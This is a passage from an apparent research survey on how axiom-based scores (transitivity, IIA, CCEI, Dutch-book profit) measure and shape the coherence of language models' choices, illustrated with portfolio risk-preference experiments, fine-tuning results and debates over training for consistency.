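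Buchanan and Foster suggest that a larger κ makes the model more sensitive to the content of each option, so that it re-evaluates the original pair when a third portfolio appears. They may be right, but the continuity scores suggest that training changed other things too. Multiplying every logit by the same number can't change which option has the highest logit at any point on a path, so it can't turn a pass into a failure.

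The label-invariance score stayed the same because training had nearly removed the position bonus, and a gap of almost zero stays small at any scale. The table of indices therefore lists label invariance as a score that scale does not necessarily change.

The sweep also shows that a developer could raise a model's IIA score without making its preferences more stable, by training it to be less decisive. Telling a model to reason before answering makes it more decisive. In Llama 3.1 (8B), reasoning raised κ from 0.039 to 0.182. If the third option still shifted the model's preferences by 4.2 points of return, its IIA score would fall from 0.92 to 0.64. Buchanan and Foster did not report IIA scores with reasoning, but anyone who does should also report κ.

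### Temperature

Lowering the temperature has the same effect as raising the scale, because choice probabilities depend on κ/τ. Halving the temperature doubles every shift in log-odds, which lowers the IIA score even though the logits are unchanged. If every menu had the typical shift in the table, Gemma 4 would score about 0.41 at temperature 2 and Llama 3.1 (8B) would score about 0.33 at temperature 0.1, reversing their order.

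The completeness index usually moves the other way. Llama 3.1 (70B) scores 0.758 at temperature 1. If one label had all of that probability and a single other token had the rest, the score would rise to about 0.91 at temperature 0.5, because lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token.

Temperature also affects yes-or-no indices when researchers sample answers. *LLM Prompt Consistency*, a documentation page for the choice-testing software package prefgraph, describes a test of GPT-4o Mini at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The test covers every pair from a set of five options, then random menus of two to four. According to the page, a stable 80–20 preference will produce violations at 0.7 simply because the model sometimes draws the less likely answer.

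Temperature has a large effect when there is only one answer per pair. If a model ranks A above B above C and follows that ranking 80% of the time in each of the three choices, single answers will form a cycle 16% of the time. With the same logits at temperature 1, each choice would follow the ranking about 73% of the time, and cycles would form 20% of the time. At temperature 0 there would be no cycles. prefgraph recommends a run at temperature 0, on the grounds that violations that disappear there come from sampling. This is a sensible check for cycles, but it doesn't measure how strong a preference is, so it can't replace repeated sampling for IIA.

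### Sampled scores and scores from logits

Sampling error lowers the IIA scores of the Claude and GPT models, which makes it unfair to compare them with models scored from their logits. The simplest remedy is to add the same kind of sampling error to the open-weight models' scores. For each open-weight model, a researcher can simulate 50 answers per menu from the known probabilities, score them the same way as the Claude and GPT answers, and repeat this many times. The resulting range of scores would show how much of the difference between two models could come from sampling. This takes little computation because it needs no new queries.

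Liu and colleagues solve a similar problem for transitivity by scoring subsets of a fixed size. They draw up to 1,000 random subsets of K items from each data set, which lets them compare a data set of 20 items with one of 200. Scores for sets of three and sets of five still aren't comparable, because random choices are transitive much less often across five items than across three.

### Thresholds

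A threshold turns a graded result into a pass or a fail, and its effect depends on how decisive the model is. In Wasson and colleagues' moral comparisons, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek look similar with a required majority of 50%, but at 90% GPT-5.2 still passes half of its sets while DeepSeek passes none.

In the portfolio experiment, Gemma 4 reaches a 90% majority when two portfolios differ in utility by about 1.5 points of return, whereas Llama 3.1 (8B) reaches it only when they differ by 57. Under the utility function fitted to Llama's choices, the best and worst portfolios on the grid differ by about 40 points, so Llama would fail the high-certainty test on any set of these portfolios, even though its transitivity score is 0.994.

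Wasson and colleagues suggest different thresholds for different purposes. They suggest the high-certainty model for high-stakes work governed by a protocol, where a system should apply one ordering every time. They suggest the mixture model, which allows several orderings, for a system whose users have different moral commitments.

For budget choices, comparing a model's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) with that of random choosers is more informative than applying a fixed cut-off, because some tests are harder than others. The economist Hal Varian suggested a cut-off of 0.95. GPT-3.5's average CCEI meets it in the baseline of the first budget experiment but not in either variation. In the budget experiment on moral opinions, a CCEI of 0.333 was far below that cut-off but still significantly better than random choice.

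Bayes factors are hard to compare directly because their maximum values can differ. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the maximum is about 20 for the mixture model and 8 for weak stochastic transitivity, because the mixture model is less likely to hold before seeing the data.

The same threshold therefore requires different levels of confidence for the two models. A Bayes factor of 3.16, the cut-off for "substantial" evidence, means that weak stochastic transitivity has a 38% chance of holding, but the mixture model has only a 16% chance. So there can be "substantial" evidence for the mixture model even when it is probably false. Its higher maximum Bayes factor may also help explain why Song and colleagues usually select it as the best model when they compare the two.

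### Composite scores

Combining several scores into one is convenient. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* covers six domains, from psychology to game theory, and concludes that models show a high overall level of rationality. Tak and colleagues treat their axiom scores as a summary of how coherent a model's preferences are, and conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

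That conclusion is too strong. The score does not measure how much a violation harms the user, and the completeness test counts position bias as a failure when two options are nearly equally good. The twelve models in the portfolio experiment answered without reasoning first, yet all preferred the better portfolio whenever one was better on both attributes.

Buchanan and Foster wisely don't combine their six indices. In a simple average, the random program would score 0.83, ahead of ten of the twelve models. Llama 3.1 (8B) would come first with 0.94 and Gemma 4 last with 0.68. The random program would lose points only for monotonicity and transitivity, which the models nearly always satisfy, and would gain far more for label invariance and IIA.

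The ranking also depends on which indices are included. Without label invariance, Gemma 2 drops from second place to ninth. Adjusting each score for chance would help with monotonicity and transitivity, but not with label invariance or IIA, where choosing at random already gives the maximum score.

Andrews offers a better way to get a single number, which is to choose a theory and measure departures from a condition that is necessary and sufficient for it. The CCEI does this for utility maximisation, apart from exact ties in cost. A perfect score on such a measure has a clear meaning, whereas a perfect average over selected axioms does not. But Andrews has separate penalties for beliefs, budget choices and choices under uncertainty, and their units differ, so a Dutch-book loss of 0.05 per dollar staked is not equivalent to a CCEI of 0.95.

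### Raw shifts and what users see

Most of these problems would be easier to solve if researchers published the log-odds for each menu, along with κ and the temperature. Readers could then calculate the average shift in logits or utility, count reversals, or predict the scores at another temperature. Even a median IIA score would help because, unlike an average, it can be converted directly into the median shift.

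One objection is that users get choices, not logits or units of utility. If adding a third portfolio changes a model's answers from 50–50 to 94–6, the user has little reason to care that the model's utilities moved by less than two points. Estimating κ also requires a utility function that fits the model's choices, but measuring probabilities doesn't.

Probabilities do matter more for predicting what a deployed model will do, but the IIA score is a poor guide to them because it leaves out the starting point. Suppose one portfolio is better than another by 5 points of return, according to the model's own utility function, and a third portfolio shifts the odds towards the worse one by the typical amount in the table. Leaving aside choices of the third portfolio, the chance of choosing the better one changes as follows:

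| Model | IIA score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 55% | 51% |

A user facing this choice would be much better off with Gemma, despite its lower IIA score. But if the two portfolios were evenly matched, the same shifts would raise Gemma's probability of choosing one of them from 50% to 94%, and Llama's only from 50% to 54%. A seller who could add a bad portfolio to the menu would therefore have much more influence over Gemma's choice. Researchers assessing that risk should report the change in probability on close pairs, at the temperature the deployed model will use.

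## What the scores are used for: estimating preferences and training models

Researchers use axiom scores to decide whether a model has a preference stable enough to measure, to train models to choose more consistently, and to warn that a trader could take money from a model's user. A bad score is more informative than a good one in all three uses.

### Checking for a preference before measuring it

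Buchanan and Foster test the axioms before they estimate each model's attitude to risk. The order matters because a computer will fit a utility function to any set of choices, even one full of cycles that no utility function can explain.

Their utility function for a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. It follows from assuming that a return of x is worth x − βx² to the model. If R stands for σ² + μ², the log-odds gap between two portfolios should be

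Δz = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

where κ is the scale parameter and Δ means the difference between the two portfolios. If a model is indifferent between a portfolio with a 12% return and a 40% standard deviation and one with 6% and 20%, then Δμ is 6, ΔR is 1,308, and β must be 6/1,308, or about 0.0046. In practice few pairs are exact ties, so for open-weight models the researchers fit a regression to the gaps from up to 680 pairs and divide the slope for R by the slope for return. Doubling every logit doubles both slopes, so β doesn't depend on temperature or scale.

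All twelve models have a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Starting from a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, Qwen would give up about 1.6 percentage points of return to bring the standard deviation down to 20%, while Ministral would give up 6.7.

### Estimates that change with the wording

The estimates hardly depend on which portfolios the researchers use. When they replaced their chosen pairs with random ones, no open-weight model's β moved by more than about 12%. But some estimates changed a great deal when they reworded the prompt:

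| Model | β, original | β, compact | β, neutral | Lowest transitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 0.968 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 0.966 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 0.963 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.901 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.893 |
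| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.890 |

Llama 3.1 (8B) has the least stable β in the table, although its transitivity score never falls below 0.979, the highest minimum of the seven models. It is the second most risk-averse model with the original wording but almost indifferent to risk with the compact layout. Qwen 3 (8B) has a much lower minimum transitivity score but a much steadier β.

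A transitivity test can't detect such a change, because choices that follow the formula never form a cycle, whatever the value of β. The quality of the fit doesn't show it either, since the utility function explains 89% of the variation in Llama's gaps under both the original and the compact wording.

Llama's estimate is sensitive to small changes because its κ is so small. Between the two wordings, the slope for R changed by only 0.00035 logits, which would move Gemma 4's β by about 0.0002. But the fitted utilities still predict a difference in Llama's choices. If it were offered a portfolio with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 20%, or one with a 16% return and a standard deviation of 50%, Llama would take the riskier one 35% of the time with the original wording and 52% with the compact one.

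Telling a model to explain its reasoning first also changed β. It fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 in Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 in Ministral, but rose in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 (8B).

A low transitivity score is a good reason to distrust an estimate of β. A high score means that some ranking comes close to explaining the choices for the menus and prompt wording tested. It doesn't guarantee that the quadratic formula is right or that the same β will apply to another prompt. A researcher can check by estimating β with one wording and using it to predict the choices made under another.

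Buchanan and Foster also set no pass mark in advance. They estimated β for all twelve language models even though every one violated independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which their random utility model implies. The estimates come from menus of two portfolios, so these violations don't affect them directly, but predictions from them for longer menus could be badly wrong.

### Training a model towards a chosen attitude to risk

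A developer may be able to change a model's attitude to risk if it doesn't suit the user. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two targets: a β of 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) and a β of 0.0045 (more cautious). For every training menu, they calculated the gap that the target utility function implies and adjusted the model to bring its own gap closer to that value. In the earlier example (12% and 40% against 6% and 20%), the target gap at a κ of 1 is 5.9 logits for the first β and 0.1 for the second.

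They trained each target in two ways. One version mainly matched the gaps. The other also penalised axiom violations, such as a preference between identical portfolios, a cycle, or a change in the odds when a worse third portfolio appears. The table includes a rough conversion of the IIA scores into points of return, made by dividing the typical shift in logits by κ:

| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Label invariance | Transitivity | IIA | IIA shift in points of return | Estimated β |
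|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 4.2 | 0.0091 |
| Target 0.0045, gaps only | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.587 | 1.3 | 0.0045 |
| Target 0.0045, with axiom penalties | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 | 0.6 | 0.0046 |
| Target 0.0001, gaps only | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.355 | 2.1 | 0.0001 |
| Target 0.0001, with axiom penalties | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The fine-tuned models reproduced the targets closely on menus they had not seen in training. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of the final estimates, but both fall outside the intervals calculated from the reported standard errors (0.000087 ± 0.000006 and 0.00456 ± 0.00003). The differences are far too small to matter to an investor.

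For the cautious target, adding the axiom penalties raised the IIA score from 0.587 to 0.800, while transitivity fell from 0.999 to 0.958. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between the two axioms, because the two versions were probably not scored on the same triads. The lower transitivity score comes from 5 cycles in 120 directional triads, but the higher one, 0.9994 before rounding, is impossible with 120 triads, since a single cycle would reduce it to 0.992. The triads used for the version with penalties may have been harder. The other target showed no trade-off, as transitivity stayed at 1.000 while IIA rose from 0.355 to 0.948.

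The rise to 0.800 still leaves the score below the original model's 0.920. Fine-tuning made the model far more decisive, raising κ from 0.039 to about 0.7, and a higher κ lowers the IIA score even if preferences are equally stable. Measured in points of return, however, adding a third portfolio had less effect on all four fine-tuned models than on the original.

All of these tests use portfolios, and Buchanan and Foster don't report whether the fine-tuned models' new caution carries over to decisions about insurance or a mortgage. They also don't report whether the models keep the same β when someone rewords the prompt. That would be the first thing to check, given how much rewording changed the original model's estimate.

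### Penalties that need no labels

In early 2026 Andrews proposed training models for consistency without first choosing a utility function, as Buchanan and Foster had to. A program generates related problems, the model answers them, and the program calculates how far the answers are from fitting any coherent beliefs or utilities. The training penalty could be the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book, the shortfall of the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) from 1, or a similar measure for choices under uncertainty. Nobody has to supply correct answers or wait for outcomes. A second model could invent the problems, concentrating on those where the first does badly.

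Andrews's main argument for these penalties is that they come from conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example that makes the advantage clear. They asked a model about a stock's return on the next day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave these probabilities:

- between −1 and 0: 40.00%
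- between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- between −1 and 1: 81.67%

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they fall 3.3 percentage points short. A benchmark that only checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% would miss this. The Dutch-book profit detects any such inconsistency, because by de Finetti's theorem it is zero only if the whole set of answers is coherent.

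This guarantee covers only the answers already collected. Adding questions cannot lower the measured profit and often raises it. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together to questions about each stock separately, the average profit rose by 0.0024 per dollar staked.

Such a penalty can also reward useless answers, because a model could reduce it to zero by giving absurd but coherent probabilities or by splitting every budget evenly. Andrews therefore proposes adding the penalties to other training signals rather than training on them alone.

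Evidence that this training would work is still indirect. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for forecasting real events and found that its forecasts also became more consistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar found that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when they asked all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt. The model can evidently produce coherent probabilities when given related questions together, so training might teach it to take the related questions into account even when a user asks only one. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes a limited form of Dutch book as a training objective for language models.

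### Training on consistent examples

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev put the axiom into the training data instead of penalising violations. The model they used, Amazon's Chronos-2, forecasts time series and is not a language model, so the results show what the method can do but not that it would work on a chatbot.

They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers, each with 50 budgets to spend on three goods. For each budget, a program drew a random basket and kept it only if the shopper's whole history still satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). They fine-tuned Chronos-2 on these histories, then tested it on 154 real people from an earlier experiment. Given 35 of each person's choices, the model predicted the ones that followed.

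Fine-tuning reduced the average prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Predictions of the next 10 choices improved for 121 of the 154 people, even though only 20 people satisfied GARP throughout.

It's not clear how much of this improvement comes from GARP. The artificial shoppers also spent exactly their whole budget every time, as the experiment required of real people, and Chronos-2's predictions may not have followed that rule before fine-tuning. A model that learned only that people buy less when prices rise and always spend $100 might do nearly as well. Aguiar and Kashaev don't report the obvious control, which would be to fine-tune another copy on random baskets that use up the budget but violate GARP.

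They also criticise Andrews's penalties. A penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it. They add that the CCEI is an unreliable measure, citing Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found that people's scores depend heavily on the design of the test. The first two criticisms apply to almost any penalty. The third is less damaging than it sounds, because a training penalty only has to fall as choices become more consistent, not rank individuals reliably. Andrews's penalty for incoherent probabilities also doesn't use the CCEI. Aguiar and Kashaev nevertheless regard the two methods as complementary.

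### Dutch books in practice

Incoherence can cost money as well as make estimates unreliable. Andrews cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who pointed out that a trader can exploit language models with Dutch books against their probabilities and money pumps against their preferences. They also proposed post-processing the models' outputs to remove these weaknesses.

Andrews and Sarkar measured how incoherent models' probabilities are. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events on the next day, each in a separate session, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the most coherent was the older GPT-OSS-120B. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.002 per dollar staked against its probabilities, compared with 0.199 for the least coherent model, Mistral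 Small 3.2.

The guaranteed profit also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the probability that changes most. In the example with the three ranges, changing each probability by 1.1 percentage points is enough, and the profit is 0.011. Mistral would typically have to change at least one of its 14 probabilities by about 20 percentage points.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% significantly raised the profit, as did mentioning a morning coffee. The largest increase, to roughly ten times the original level, came when the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of this model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

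More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. This supports using low coherence as an early warning of inaccurate forecasts when the outcomes are not yet known. But the differences in accuracy were small, and the training data of some newer models may have included the stock returns.

Researchers disagree about whether the size of the profit matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no finding, because a bettor can make any guaranteed profit as large as they like by raising the stakes. That is true in theory, but in practice users have a limited amount to bet and traders have costs. Fees could easily wipe out a profit of 0.2%, but not one of 20%.

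### From a cycle to a loss

The link between a low score and a financial loss is less direct for preferences. The post *there are no coherence theorems* points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. Showing that someone who violates the theorem's axioms will lose money requires a separate argument, usually a money pump.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) answers the best-known objections to money-pump arguments. One objection is that a chooser with foresight would see the trap and refuse the first trade. Gustafsson agrees that this defeats the standard money pump but describes other versions that work even on choosers with foresight. Another objection is that a chooser could make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson argues that this idea runs into problems once someone spells out how it would work.

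A language model's foresight depends partly on how people use it. In the portfolio experiment, every question goes to a new session, so the model can't notice that it is about to buy back what it just sold. An agent that keeps a record of its trades might notice. Researchers could test this by giving an agent money and letting a trader try to take it through trades, which would be more informative than inferring a loss from a transitivity score.

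A trader may be able to exploit a model even if its preferences are perfectly transitive. Suppose Llama 3.1 (8B) manages a portfolio with a 10% return, and a trader repeatedly offers to replace it with one that is identical except that its return is one percentage point lower. Llama's κ is so small that, according to its fitted utility function, it would accept about 49% of these offers at temperature 1. After ten offers, the user would have lost about five points of return. Even Gemma 4 would accept about one offer in five. These losses come from random draws, so running the model at temperature 0 would prevent them. Cycles and position bias would then be the main dangers.

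### Should developers want coherent models?

A model's preferences can be perfectly coherent and still be bad. For example, an adviser that always recommends its employer's most expensive fund never chooses in a cycle. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences but that some of those preferences were objectionable. Andrews accepts this but replies that coherence makes bad aims easier to find, because researchers can only estimate a utility function if one fits the choices. This is a good reason to measure coherence but a weaker reason to train for it, since making a model with bad aims more consistent could also make it pursue them more effectively. Developers should therefore check what a model prefers before they train it to be more consistent.

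Another objection is that a model can earn excellent scores by following a very simple rule. Buchanan and Foster trained one model towards a β of 0.0001. To a chooser with that β, the largest difference in risk on their grid of portfolios is worth only 0.3 points of return, while unequal returns differ by at least one point. The target therefore amounts to choosing the higher return and considering risk only to break ties. The trained model scored between 0.933 and 1.000 on all six indices, a better set of scores than any of the twelve original models achieved. Yet it would choose an 18% return with a standard deviation of 55% over a 17% return with a standard deviation of 10%, which would be bad advice for most people about to retire.

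Unlike the scores alone, the estimate of β can distinguish this rule from careful judgement, because a value near zero shows that the model ignores risk. For budget choices, a researcher can similarly check whether the model buys different amounts when prices change. Reporting the fitted preference with the axiom scores answers most of this objection.

Some philosophers and AI researchers reject this approach. Andrews cites Tan and colleagues (2025) as disputing whether rational choice theory is a suitable foundation for language models' behaviour. One reply is that the scores don't require a model to have real preferences. For example, a model that chooses in a cycle can lose a bank customer's money whether or not it has real preferences.

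That reply works well when a model acts for one person with a fairly clear goal, such as saving for retirement, but less well when the same model answers moral questions for millions of people who disagree. No single utility function represents all of them, and a penalty for inconsistency could teach the model to give everyone the same ranking.
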